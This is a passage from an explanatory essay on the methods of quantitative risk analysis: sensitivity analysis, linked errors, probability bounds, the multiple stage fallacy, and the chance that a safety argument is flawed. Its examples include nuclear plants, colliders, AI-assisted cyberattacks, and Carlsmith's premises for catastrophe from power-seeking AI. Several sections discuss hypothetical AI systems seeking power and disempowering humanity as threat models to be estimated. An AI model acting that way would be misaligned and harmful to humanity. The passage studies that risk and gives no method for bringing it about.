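A test that varies one input at a time from the middle of its range stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube of possible input values. That sphere fills 52% of the cube for three inputs, about 8% (π³/384) for six, and only 0.25% for ten. These figures overstate the test's coverage, because it explores only a few lines inside the sphere.

The objection applies only partly to a model that simply multiplies its inputs. One-at-a-time tests are adequate for linear models, in which each input adds its own fixed effect, and taking logarithms makes a product linear. If raising one factor triples the result and raising another doubles it, raising both must multiply it by six. The bars of the tornado diagram are therefore enough to calculate the result for any combination of the inputs' high and low values.

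A reader may mistake the longest bar for the range of the result. In the earlier example with six factors that each had an error factor of 3, every bar would run from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 330, but the 90% interval for the product was much wider, from 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) found that some published papers make this mistake.

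Many risk models also add, compare or cap quantities, and then the bars may not show the danger at all. For example, a power station behind a 10.5-metre sea wall might face a storm surge of 4 to 8 metres, with a central value of 6, and waves that add 1 to 3 metres, with a central value of 2. Raising only the surge to its maximum gives 10 metres, and raising only the waves gives 9, so a one-at-a-time test shows no flood. When both are at their maximum, the water reaches 11 metres and comes over the wall.

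Global methods avoid this by changing all the inputs together. A Monte Carlo simulation already does so, and an analyst can plot its results against the values drawn for each input to see which inputs matter. But many researchers who run a simulation then rank the inputs with one-at-a-time tests. Saltelli and his co-authors noticed this particularly in medicine, economics and finance.

Estimates of how often researchers use the weaker method vary a lot. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli's article for the Spanish university science magazine UABDivulga, put the share of seriously deficient analyses at about 96%. For the 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues read 280 highly cited papers and found one-at-a-time tests in 34% and global methods in 41%. The rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. The 96% figure is probably too high because it came from a computer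 search for the names of global methods, which would miss a paper that used simple scatter plots. Still, the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of the papers.

### What would change the decision

A large change in the result may not change what anybody should do. Saltelli recommends that analysts test the answer a model is supposed to provide, not just its output. One way is threshold analysis, in which the analyst finds the input value that would reverse a decision.

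Suppose a foundation will pay for work on AI risk if the total probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If P is the current total and T the threshold, the value of Xᵢ that brings the total exactly to the threshold is:

Xᵢ* = Xᵢ × T / P

A reader who changes only one of Carlsmith's six numbers would have to lower the third premise from 40% to below 7.8%, or the first from 65% to below 12.7%, to reverse the decision. Some readers do hold views like these, and they can use the analysis to see what they would have to defend. If the foundation's threshold were 10%, the total could reach it through a single change only if the third or fifth premise rose to 78%. Certainty about any one of the other four would leave the total below 8%.

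Threshold analysis that moves only one input has the same weakness as a tornado diagram. Halving any three of Carlsmith's probabilities lowers the result to 0.64%, so a sceptic can get below 1% without taking an extreme view of any single premise.

A further step is to calculate the value of information, which is the difference between the expected outcome of a decision made after learning an input and the expected outcome of the best decision available now. The earlier calculation that inspecting a dam could be worth up to £7.1 million used this method.

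In the example with one very uncertain factor and five fairly certain ones, the mean risk is about 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cost £100 billion, the expected loss is about £10 million, so a safeguard that removes the risk for £35 million is not worth buying. The table shows how much it would be worth to learn the values of the factors before deciding.

| What the buyer learns | Could it justify the £35 million safeguard? | Approximate value |
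|---|---|---|
| The first factor | Yes, if it is above about 9% | £2 million |
| One of the other five | No; even at 100%, the expected loss would be only £31 million | Nothing |
| All of the other five | Yes, if several are high together | Over £500,000 |

Each of the five smaller factors accounts for about 6% of the log variance. Learning just one of them would be useless here, but learning all five would be worth something because together they could change the decision. Even a factor that accounts for much of the variance can be worth nothing to learn. The first factor accounts for 69% of the log variance, but if the safeguard cost £400 million, learning that factor could raise the expected loss only to about £380 million, which is too little to justify the safeguard.

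### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) uses simulations to compare sources of uncertainty in nine AI risk models, which cover attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. Each model multiplies the four quantities described earlier, from the number of attackers to the damage per successful attack, to get an expected annual loss in dollars.

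The study ran each model at three levels of AI capability. At the lowest, attackers got no significant help from AI. The middle level represented the best systems available in 2025, when the study was done, and the highest represented a hypothetical system able to complete every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. The middle level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, and the highest level raised it further. In almost all the models, the distribution of the loss became wider and flatter as capability increased.

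Some of this widening would occur even if the experts were equally sure at every capability level. If AI doubles every possible loss, it also doubles the spread in dollars. To remove this effect, Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions for one ransomware model that both human and simulated experts had assessed. The human experts' distributions still developed heavier tails as capability rose, which suggests they were less certain about stronger systems. The simulated experts' distributions showed no such pattern.

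To find out which factors caused the spread, they used Borgonovo's delta index. For each possible value of an input, this index compares the whole distribution of the result with the distribution it would have if that value were known. If f(y) is the first distribution and f(y | Xᵢ) the second, then:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

The integral measures the area between the two curves, and the average is over the possible values of Xᵢ. An index of 0 means that learning the input would not change the distribution. Unlike a Sobol index, delta reflects the whole shape of the distribution, which is useful when rare, very large losses dominate the variance. Delta also stays the same if the result is converted to logarithms, so it avoids the discrepancy between 69% and 38% in the six-factor example.

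No single factor was enough to explain the spread in any of the nine models. Murray and colleagues took this to mean that all four contribute similarly, but one factor can contribute far more than the others without explaining the whole spread. In the six-factor example, the first factor contributes far more than any other, yet learning it still leaves an error factor of 4.7. The four factors contribute similarly only if their indices are close together.

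They also measured which factors contributed most to the increase in expected loss, which are not necessarily the most uncertain factors. Because expected loss is a product, each factor's share of the increase is proportional to the logarithm of the number it is multiplied by. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the damage per attack by half, the additional attackers would account for 63% of the increase and the additional damage per attack for 37%. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker never was.

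The ranges came from people and language models, so this analysis cannot show which factors are most uncertain in the world. Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine models, the ransomware model, and experts simulated by language models provided the estimates for the other eight. When the simulated experts also assessed the ransomware model, they expected much smaller increases in risk than the humans did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They sometimes gave narrower ranges for attackers with AI than the researchers had given for attackers without it. Murray and colleagues think these narrower ranges help explain why the estimated loss fell in two models at the middle level of capability.

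A delta index calculated from such ranges summarises what the respondents were unsure about. If they were overconfident about the damage per attack, the index for that input would be too low, and the analysis would not reveal the error. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present the models as a starting point for experts to criticise.

### Varying only the convenient inputs

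A sensitivity analysis can also mislead if the analyst fixes an uncertain input or understates its uncertainty. Suppose the analyst in the six-factor example sets the first factor to exactly 1% and varies the other five. The error factor of the result drops from 16 to 4.7, and a reader who saw only the final range could not tell whether the analyst had resolved the largest uncertainty or ignored it. Giving the first factor an error factor of 2 would make the problem harder to notice, because the result would have an error factor of 5.5 and the sensitivity analysis would show six equally important inputs.

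Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, use the Dutch term "lampposting" for careful study of the least relevant uncertainties, after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Their main example is the safety model for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which combined 286 smaller models. It assumed that water would seep through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied that some water had travelled at about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. Later teams got conflicting results when they tried to repeat the chlorine measurements, but a sensitivity analysis confined to the original range could not have shown what would happen if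 the water moved that fast.

Analysts may also have a motive to keep ranges narrow, because including every uncertainty can produce a range too wide to support any conclusion, and whoever commissioned the analysis does not want that. Regulators also tend to play down uncertainty, while companies facing regulation often exaggerate it to delay the rules.

Saltelli and his co-authors propose extending sensitivity analysis into "sensitivity auditing", which examines the assumptions, purposes and interests behind a model as well as its numbers. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) gives a checklist of seven rules. Under three of them, auditors should look for unstated assumptions, auditors should look for uncertainty that somebody has hidden or inflated, and modellers should find the assumptions that matter before their critics do. The economist Nicholas Stern,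 for example, published a sensitivity analysis of his estimate of the cost of climate change only after others had disputed it. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and government agencies could require a sensitivity analysis with any modelling work and, where relevant, an account of the model's purpose and funding.

Auditors can list a model's assumptions, rank them by their likely effect on the result and grade the evidence for each. Assumptions with a large effect and weak evidence need the most attention. Auditors who examined a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year found 35 assumptions. They ranked the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all highest, since the studies behind the estimate had found only an association. If that assumption is false, the number of extra cases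 is zero, regardless of how many houses are near the lines.

An audit relies on judgement as much as the original model does, and opponents of a policy could use it to delay a decision indefinitely. It also does not produce a corrected number. Researchers who audited a calculation of the costs of a large nuclear accident listed 30 steps and assumptions. The people they consulted found many of them implausible or contentious, and largely rejected the model as a basis for policy.

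## Errors the range leaves out: dependence and a wrong model

Most of the simulations described so far drew each input independently, and all of them assumed the model's steps were correct. If either assumption is wrong, the published range can be far too narrow, and varying the inputs one at a time will not reveal the problem.

### Linked events and linked errors

Failures themselves can be linked, like those of the two cooling pumps in the same basement, but a factor that is properly conditional on the earlier failures already includes this link.

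An analyst's errors can be linked too. Someone who overrates a plant's maintenance will probably set several failure probabilities too low at once. If X and Y are two uncertain factors, the mean of their product is:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). It is positive if the factors tend to be too high or too low together. The mean of a product equals the product of the means only when the covariance is zero.

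Suppose a disaster takes two steps, and each has a 10% chance if the regulator is competent and a 90% chance if it is not. An analyst thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so the mean of each factor is 50%. If a different regulator oversees each step, and the competence of one tells us nothing about the other, the chance of disaster is 25%. If one regulator oversees both, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 2 = 41%

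The extra 16 percentage points are the covariance, which multiplying 50% by 50% leaves out. The analyst can reach the same figure with the chain rule. If the first step happens, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the regulator is incompetent from 50% to 90%, which makes the chance of the second step 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. A conditional credence that accounts for everything we would learn from the first step therefore includes the covariance, and adding it separately would count it twice.

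The effect grows with the number of factors. The table uses the six log-uniform factors from earlier, each between 0.1 and 1. In the last column, a single unknown sets all six, so they are always equal.

| Result | Independent errors | Fully linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 0.36% | 7.2% |
| 90% interval | 1 in 14,700 to 1 in 68 | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 2 |

The mean is 20 times higher with fully linked errors, but the median is the same. Real estimates usually fall between the two columns. Errors can also offset each other, for instance if an expert who raises one factor lowers the next to keep the total the same. The covariance is then negative and the range narrows.

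### When nobody knows the link

Sometimes an analyst knows how likely two events are separately but not how they are linked. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out the limits on the probability of both happening:

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

The probability that two events both happen is at most the probability of the less likely one. If their probabilities add up to more than 100%, the probability of both is at least the excess over 100%. For events with probabilities of 60% and 70%, the probability of both is between 30% and 60%, and it is 42% if they are independent.

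For rare events, the limits are very far apart. If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands, they could fail together as often as once in 100 demands or never. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands. The *Reactor Safety Study* used one in a million as its upper bound on the probability of three control rods failing together, each with a failure probability of one in 10,000. If nothing is known about whether or how the failures are linked, the upper limit is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

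Similar limits apply to uncertain quantities. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5. A simulation that assumes they are independent gives a 6.5% chance that the product exceeds 14. If their dependence is unknown, that chance could be anything from zero to 25%.

Varying the correlation would not reveal that whole range, because perfect correlation gives only about 13%. Reaching 25% would require the highest values of one quantity to occur with moderately high values of the other, so that as many products as possible just exceed 14. That pattern would be odd in practice, so the upper limit is more useful for checking a claim of safety than as a forecast.

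### Ranges without distributions

Ferson also asked an email list for risk analysts what they could say about the product of two numbers if they knew only that one lay between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5.

About two-thirds of the 55 who replied used interval arithmetic, which for positive numbers multiplies the two lower limits and the two upper ones:

[0.2, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.5] = [0.06, 0.20]

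Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method. Most of them gave each number a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Two people suggested a uniform distribution for the product itself.

All these answers have the same limits, 0.06 and 0.20, but the distributions add assumptions that were not in the question. Two independent uniform distributions give the product only a 2.6% chance of exceeding 0.18, because both numbers would have to be near their maximum. A uniform distribution for the product gives 14%. The information in the question allows any figure from 0% to 100%, since the product could always be 0.20. Both distributions were meant to express ignorance, but their probabilities of a result above 0.18 differ by a factor of more than five.

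Ferson accepts that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a belief about one fixed number. He objects to it in risk analysis, where he wants a distribution to show how often each value occurs. His objection is therefore weaker against credences about a single future event, which have to come from judgement. But an analyst who chooses a uniform distribution is still making a judgement and should disclose it.

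Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, recommend a probability box instead. For each value x, it gives the lowest and highest share of the distribution that could lie at or below x:

L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x)

Suppose engineers know only that a failure probability is between 0% and 10%. Any share of its distribution, from none to all, could lie above 5%. If they learn that the mean is 1%, no more than a fifth can lie at or above 5%, because a larger share would push the mean above 1% even if all the other values were zero. Learning the median would fix one point on the cumulative distribution curve. Evidence like this narrows the bounds on the distribution without requiring the engineers to choose its shape.

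A box can also be combined with an ordinary distribution. Ferson multiplies a number between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5. A simulation that treats the first number as uniform gives about a 15% chance that the product is below 1. But the chance is 50% if the first number is really 0.2, because the median product is then 1, and about 2% if it is 0.3.

If the model and the input bounds are correct, a probability box is certain to contain the true distribution, but the box can be very wide. If six factors could each be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%, which is too wide a range to help anyone decide how much to spend on safety. Ferson and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem in practice because usually only a few inputs are very uncertain. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, the box is no longer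 certain to contain the true distribution.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. With a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, it would have been 25%.

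Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used this case to warn against the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a forecaster who lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. This method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that happen. Someone who never goes above 90% for fear of overconfidence can split a certain event into 20 stages and give it a 12% chance. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises people not to use it at all.

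Silver's 2% may still have been a reasonable forecast in August. Suppose he had thought there was a 4% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would have a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 96% chance that he was a weak one, who would have a 10% chance. The chance of passing all six stages is then 2.1%. But a candidate who has passed four is almost certainly strong, and has an 81% chance of passing the other two. The forecast of 2% and the market's 75% are therefore compatible. The mistake was using 50% for the late stages without accounting for what passing the early ones would reveal. It is the same mistake as multiplying 50% by 50% in the regulator example.

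Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's warning in relation to his own six premises about AI, and agrees that people may fail to imagine how much they would learn from the earlier premises being true. His appendix gives a small example of adjusting for this. In the six-premise version, he gives a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. In the three-premise version, he gives 35% because he no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive. The adjustment is in the right direction, but no data can show whether five percentage points is enough.

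He also accepts that extra premises tend to lower the overall probability if people are reluctant to give any of them a very high probability. His three-premise version gave nearly the same figure as the six-premise one, but he doubts the exercise removes much bias because he had grown so used to the six premises. But he notes that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that some events do require many things to happen. He thinks splitting the argument into more premises might also be valuable.

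A catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true, as Carlsmith accepts. Systems that lack some of the abilities he specifies might still seek power, or somebody might release a dangerous system by accident. Participants in a later workshop on his model had trouble with the fourth premise, under which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage before taking over. A system might never cause such damage if people gradually and legally handed it power, and it might skip that stage if it took over very quickly. Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside the six premises, but he describes this adjustment as especially unprincipled.

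Multiplying probabilities is still correct when the steps are independent, and people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply them. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) relates Yudkowsky's point to claims about this mistake. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening, which surprises many people. Another post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes how listing many ways for an event to happen can inflate its estimated probability. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that the event happens through at least one of them.

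### When safety also takes many steps

Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith's structure makes catastrophe look unlikely, because six things must go wrong for it to happen. Soares thinks catastrophe is the default and many things must go right to prevent it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a similar concern. He thought readers would ask whether one or a few AI systems would take over, and he wanted them to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody releases a system that takes over.

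Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity. A reader who pictures one company will put the risk at 10%. A reader who asks whether all ten will avoid it gets a different answer:

0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of safety, or a 65% chance of catastrophe

This assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. If they share methods and make the same mistakes, the risk is between 10% and 65%. Carlsmith's premises refer to any deployed system, so a careful reader would get the same answer from either question. Lifland argues that the wording makes the 10% answer easier to give.

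The recasting also matters for people who avoid extreme answers. If catastrophe requires six steps and someone gives each an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. If safety requires six steps and the same person gives each 80%, the risk is 74%. In the first case one success is enough to prevent disaster, while in the second one failure is enough to cause it. Choosing between them requires an argument about AI and institutions, not just arithmetic.

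Asking what safety requires, instead of what catastrophe requires, also reverses the effect of parameter uncertainty on the median. In the six-factor example, catastrophe requires every step, and widening the input ranges lowered the median risk. If safety requires every step, the same widening lowers the median probability of safety and so raises the median risk. A fall in the median risk after an analyst adds uncertainty is therefore not evidence that the world is safer.

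Despite his complaint, Lifland gave Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's total. He put the risk of any AI-related existential catastrophe at 35–40%. Most of the risk he estimated therefore fits within the structure he disliked, and his disagreement with Carlsmith is mainly about the second to fifth premises. Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, but thought that a wider question about achieving a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing safe AI.

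### Two models with a different structure

Froolow, whose survey of AI risk produced the disputed 1.6%, later tested what happens if the order of events is uncertain. Carlsmith's model does not include the timing of events. Froolow built a model in which any of three outcomes prevents the other two if it happens first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, or a complete solution to the alignment problem.

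He drew the dates from survey answers and simulated the race thousands of times. The probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. He kept the probability of each step fixed at its mean, so the uncertainty about timing caused the change. The median answers put an AI catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, which would be slightly too late. A calculation using only these medians ignores the roughly one-fifth of answers that put the solution first.

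The reduction of nearly a third is less reassuring than it seems, because much of the probability moved to other disasters. Froolow's model also assumes that alignment is solved all at once and that the solution removes the danger completely. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they gave the probability of each step, in which case the race counts that possibility twice. Froolow presented the result to show that a model's structure can matter as much as its inputs, and did not claim that his model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

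Another group rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked quantities. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had consulted, whose median total was about 9%. They then judge several kinds of outside evidence, such as how often past predictions of doom or of revolutionary technology came true, and how new, more capable species have affected older ones. The program combines the two with weights:

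P = w × P(six premises) + (1 − w) × P(outside evidence)

If a user takes Carlsmith's 5%, thinks the outside evidence suggests 1%, and gives the six premises three times as much weight as that evidence, the weighted average is 4%. With equal weights, which workshop participants recommended, it is 3%. This makes a vague distrust of long arguments explicit, so others can dispute it. Carlsmith tried to allow for a similar doubt in his own figures, since he suspected that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. But the weights and the 1% are themselves judgements, and past predictions of doom are a poor comparison if AI differs from earlier dangers in the ways that matter.

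Neither model can include a danger that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts cannot give a probability to an event they cannot describe, so they tend to base their list of dangers on past ones. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers were asked to estimate the losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified. Repeating the two-team process would identify some dangers that nobody had imagined before,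 but nobody could tell how many remained.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

One can allow for unknown flaws in a risk estimate without identifying them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false:

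P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the definition of conditional probability to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance if it were. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible would make the first term zero but would not remove the second.

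The formula has a large effect on Fouchier's estimate of less than one escape in 33 billion years, or 3 in 100 billion per year. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that his six reductions fail, leaving a historical rate of one in 10,000 per year. This is generous to him, since he started from one in 2,044. The total is:

(3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is one in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so adding a seventh precaution, or using a more cautious value for each of the six, would barely change the total. The chance that the argument fails would have to be below about one in 3 million for the second term to add no more than his estimate.

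The table varies both guesses.

| Chance that the reductions fail | Total if the remaining rate is 1 in 10,000 | Total if the remaining rate is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 8 billion |

Every figure is higher than one in 33 billion, but the highest is about 8,000 times the lowest. The formula gives a strong reason to reject Fouchier's number but only a rough idea of what should replace it.

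### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Researchers modelling the rate estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious error is probably higher, because many flawed papers never attract enough attention to be retracted. It may be lower in physics than in medicine.

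People also make mistakes in simple calculations. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful and suggest that they get about one in 1,000 simple calculations wrong. They also cite a finding that 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

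They divide a sound argument into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

They give an example of each kind of failure. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that did not include radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

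The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars that Dar and colleagues used for the Brookhaven collider. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far above the risk of about 2 in a billion per year that it was supposed to establish.

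They also say the Brookhaven safety case had a demonstrated flaw, because it ignored the fact that only survivors can examine the record. Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction five years after the collider started running. But if Thomas is right that survivors need no such correction, the original argument did not have this flaw and the mistake was in the correction. Either way, the example shows that experts can disagree about whether a safety argument is sound years after officials have relied on it.

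### Guessing what happens if it fails

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a report's argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims as that it is higher. But if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any alternative figure is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total. Likewise, doubt lowers an estimate of 99%. It has little effect on an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%. If there is a one in five chance that his argument is wrong, the total is 6% if the risk in that case is 10%, and 4.2% if it is 1%.

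The more serious objection is that P(X | not A) is also a guess. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate and admit that people have very little idea what value to use. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the formula's second term would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flawed argument is one in 10,000, the risk is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without further argument.

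A physicist could reply that 0.15% is very high for an event that no accepted theory predicts. Physicists have put the risk of a black-hole disaster far lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure an argument is correct, but doubting it does not by itself make disaster likely. If Fouchier's reductions fail, the record of accidents at other laboratories suggests a rate to use for his, but there is no comparable rate for colliders destroying planets.

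The two guesses must also use the same definition of "flawed". If it includes every rounding error, the chance of a flaw may be 10%, but most such flaws leave the conclusion intact, so the chance of disaster given a flaw is tiny. If it means that the argument gives no support at all to its conclusion, the chance of disaster given a flaw is higher, but such flaws are much rarer. Multiplying the chance of any error by the chance of disaster after a total failure would greatly exaggerate the risk. Retraction rates fall somewhere between the two definitions, since a retracted paper may still have reached the right conclusion.

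Critics have also said that the formula could be used to forbid anything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, failing to drop the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the answer is one in a million still gives a total of about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

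A second argument for safety can reduce the chance of a fatal flaw. Giddings and Mangano's argument from the survival of dense stars is needed only if black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not evaporate. Even then, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here. Each of these arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real.

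The gain from a second argument depends on how closely its errors are linked to those of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If a flaw in the first raises the chance of a flaw in the second to one in ten, because the same people wrote both or both use the same theory, the chance that both are flawed rises to one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently and that safety cases draw on different theories and models.

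## What a range around a probability means

Carlsmith estimates a 5% risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and his low and high inputs give about 1% and about 40%. A credence of 5% already expresses uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, so it is hard to see what the range adds. If he thinks the answer could be 1% or 40%, he could weight the possibilities and report the average.

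According to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), when engineers present a risk curve, somebody always asks how confident they are in it. The curve already expresses their confidence, so the question becomes "How confident are you in your state of confidence?", which looks unanswerable. Kaplan and Garrick thought there was a valid idea behind the question, and gave the Lewis review's criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study* as an example.

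### Probability of frequency

They solve this by separating two things that people call probability. A frequency is the share of trials in which something happens, which one could measure, at least in a thought experiment. They use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which we have been calling a credence.

We can ask for the probability that a coin lands heads on the next toss, or for the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses. A single number answers the first question, but the second calls for a distribution over possible frequencies. If φ is the frequency of heads and p(φ) the weight on each value, the distribution also gives the single number:

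P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and we think the two equally likely. Our credence in heads is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. The range from 30% to 70% is a separate claim about the coin, and we could settle it with 10,000 tosses. The range affects other predictions. The chance of two heads in a row is 29%, compared with 25% for a fair coin, and after one head our credence in another rises to 58%.

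The *Reactor Safety Study*'s range for core melts is a claim about how often melts would happen if such reactors ran for millions of years.

Kaplan and Garrick apply the idea to any course of action by imagining it repeated many times. For a one-off catastrophe, the range depends on what varies between repetitions. Suppose we could rerun the century with the same companies and an alignment problem of the same difficulty. AI might disempower humanity in nearly every run or in almost none. A credence of 5% would then mean about a 5% chance that the frequency is close to 100% and a 95% chance that it is close to zero, so the range would cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. If the difficulty also varied between runs, the frequency might be 5% with hardly any range. Both descriptions fit the same credence, and we can't determine by experiment which to use.

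### Disagreement and different inputs

Without a frequency to be wrong about, a range can still mean several things.

| Reading | What "5%, between 1% and 40%" would claim |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | Informed people give figures from 1% to 40% |
| Different inputs | The model gives 1% with low inputs and 40% with high ones |
| Expected movement | After a stated amount of further inquiry, the author expects to hold a figure between 1% and 40% |
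| Imprecise belief | The evidence does not support any one number, so the author's belief is the whole range |

Disagreement can produce a wide range even if nobody in the group feels uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, taken from the campaign group PauseAI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10–25%. If an analyst pooled these estimates into a range from 0.01% to 25%, it would describe neither man's belief.

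Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically, so disagreement should shrink as people share what they know. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that their disagreement comes partly from how familiar they are with the main ideas of AI safety. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument barely changed either side's views.

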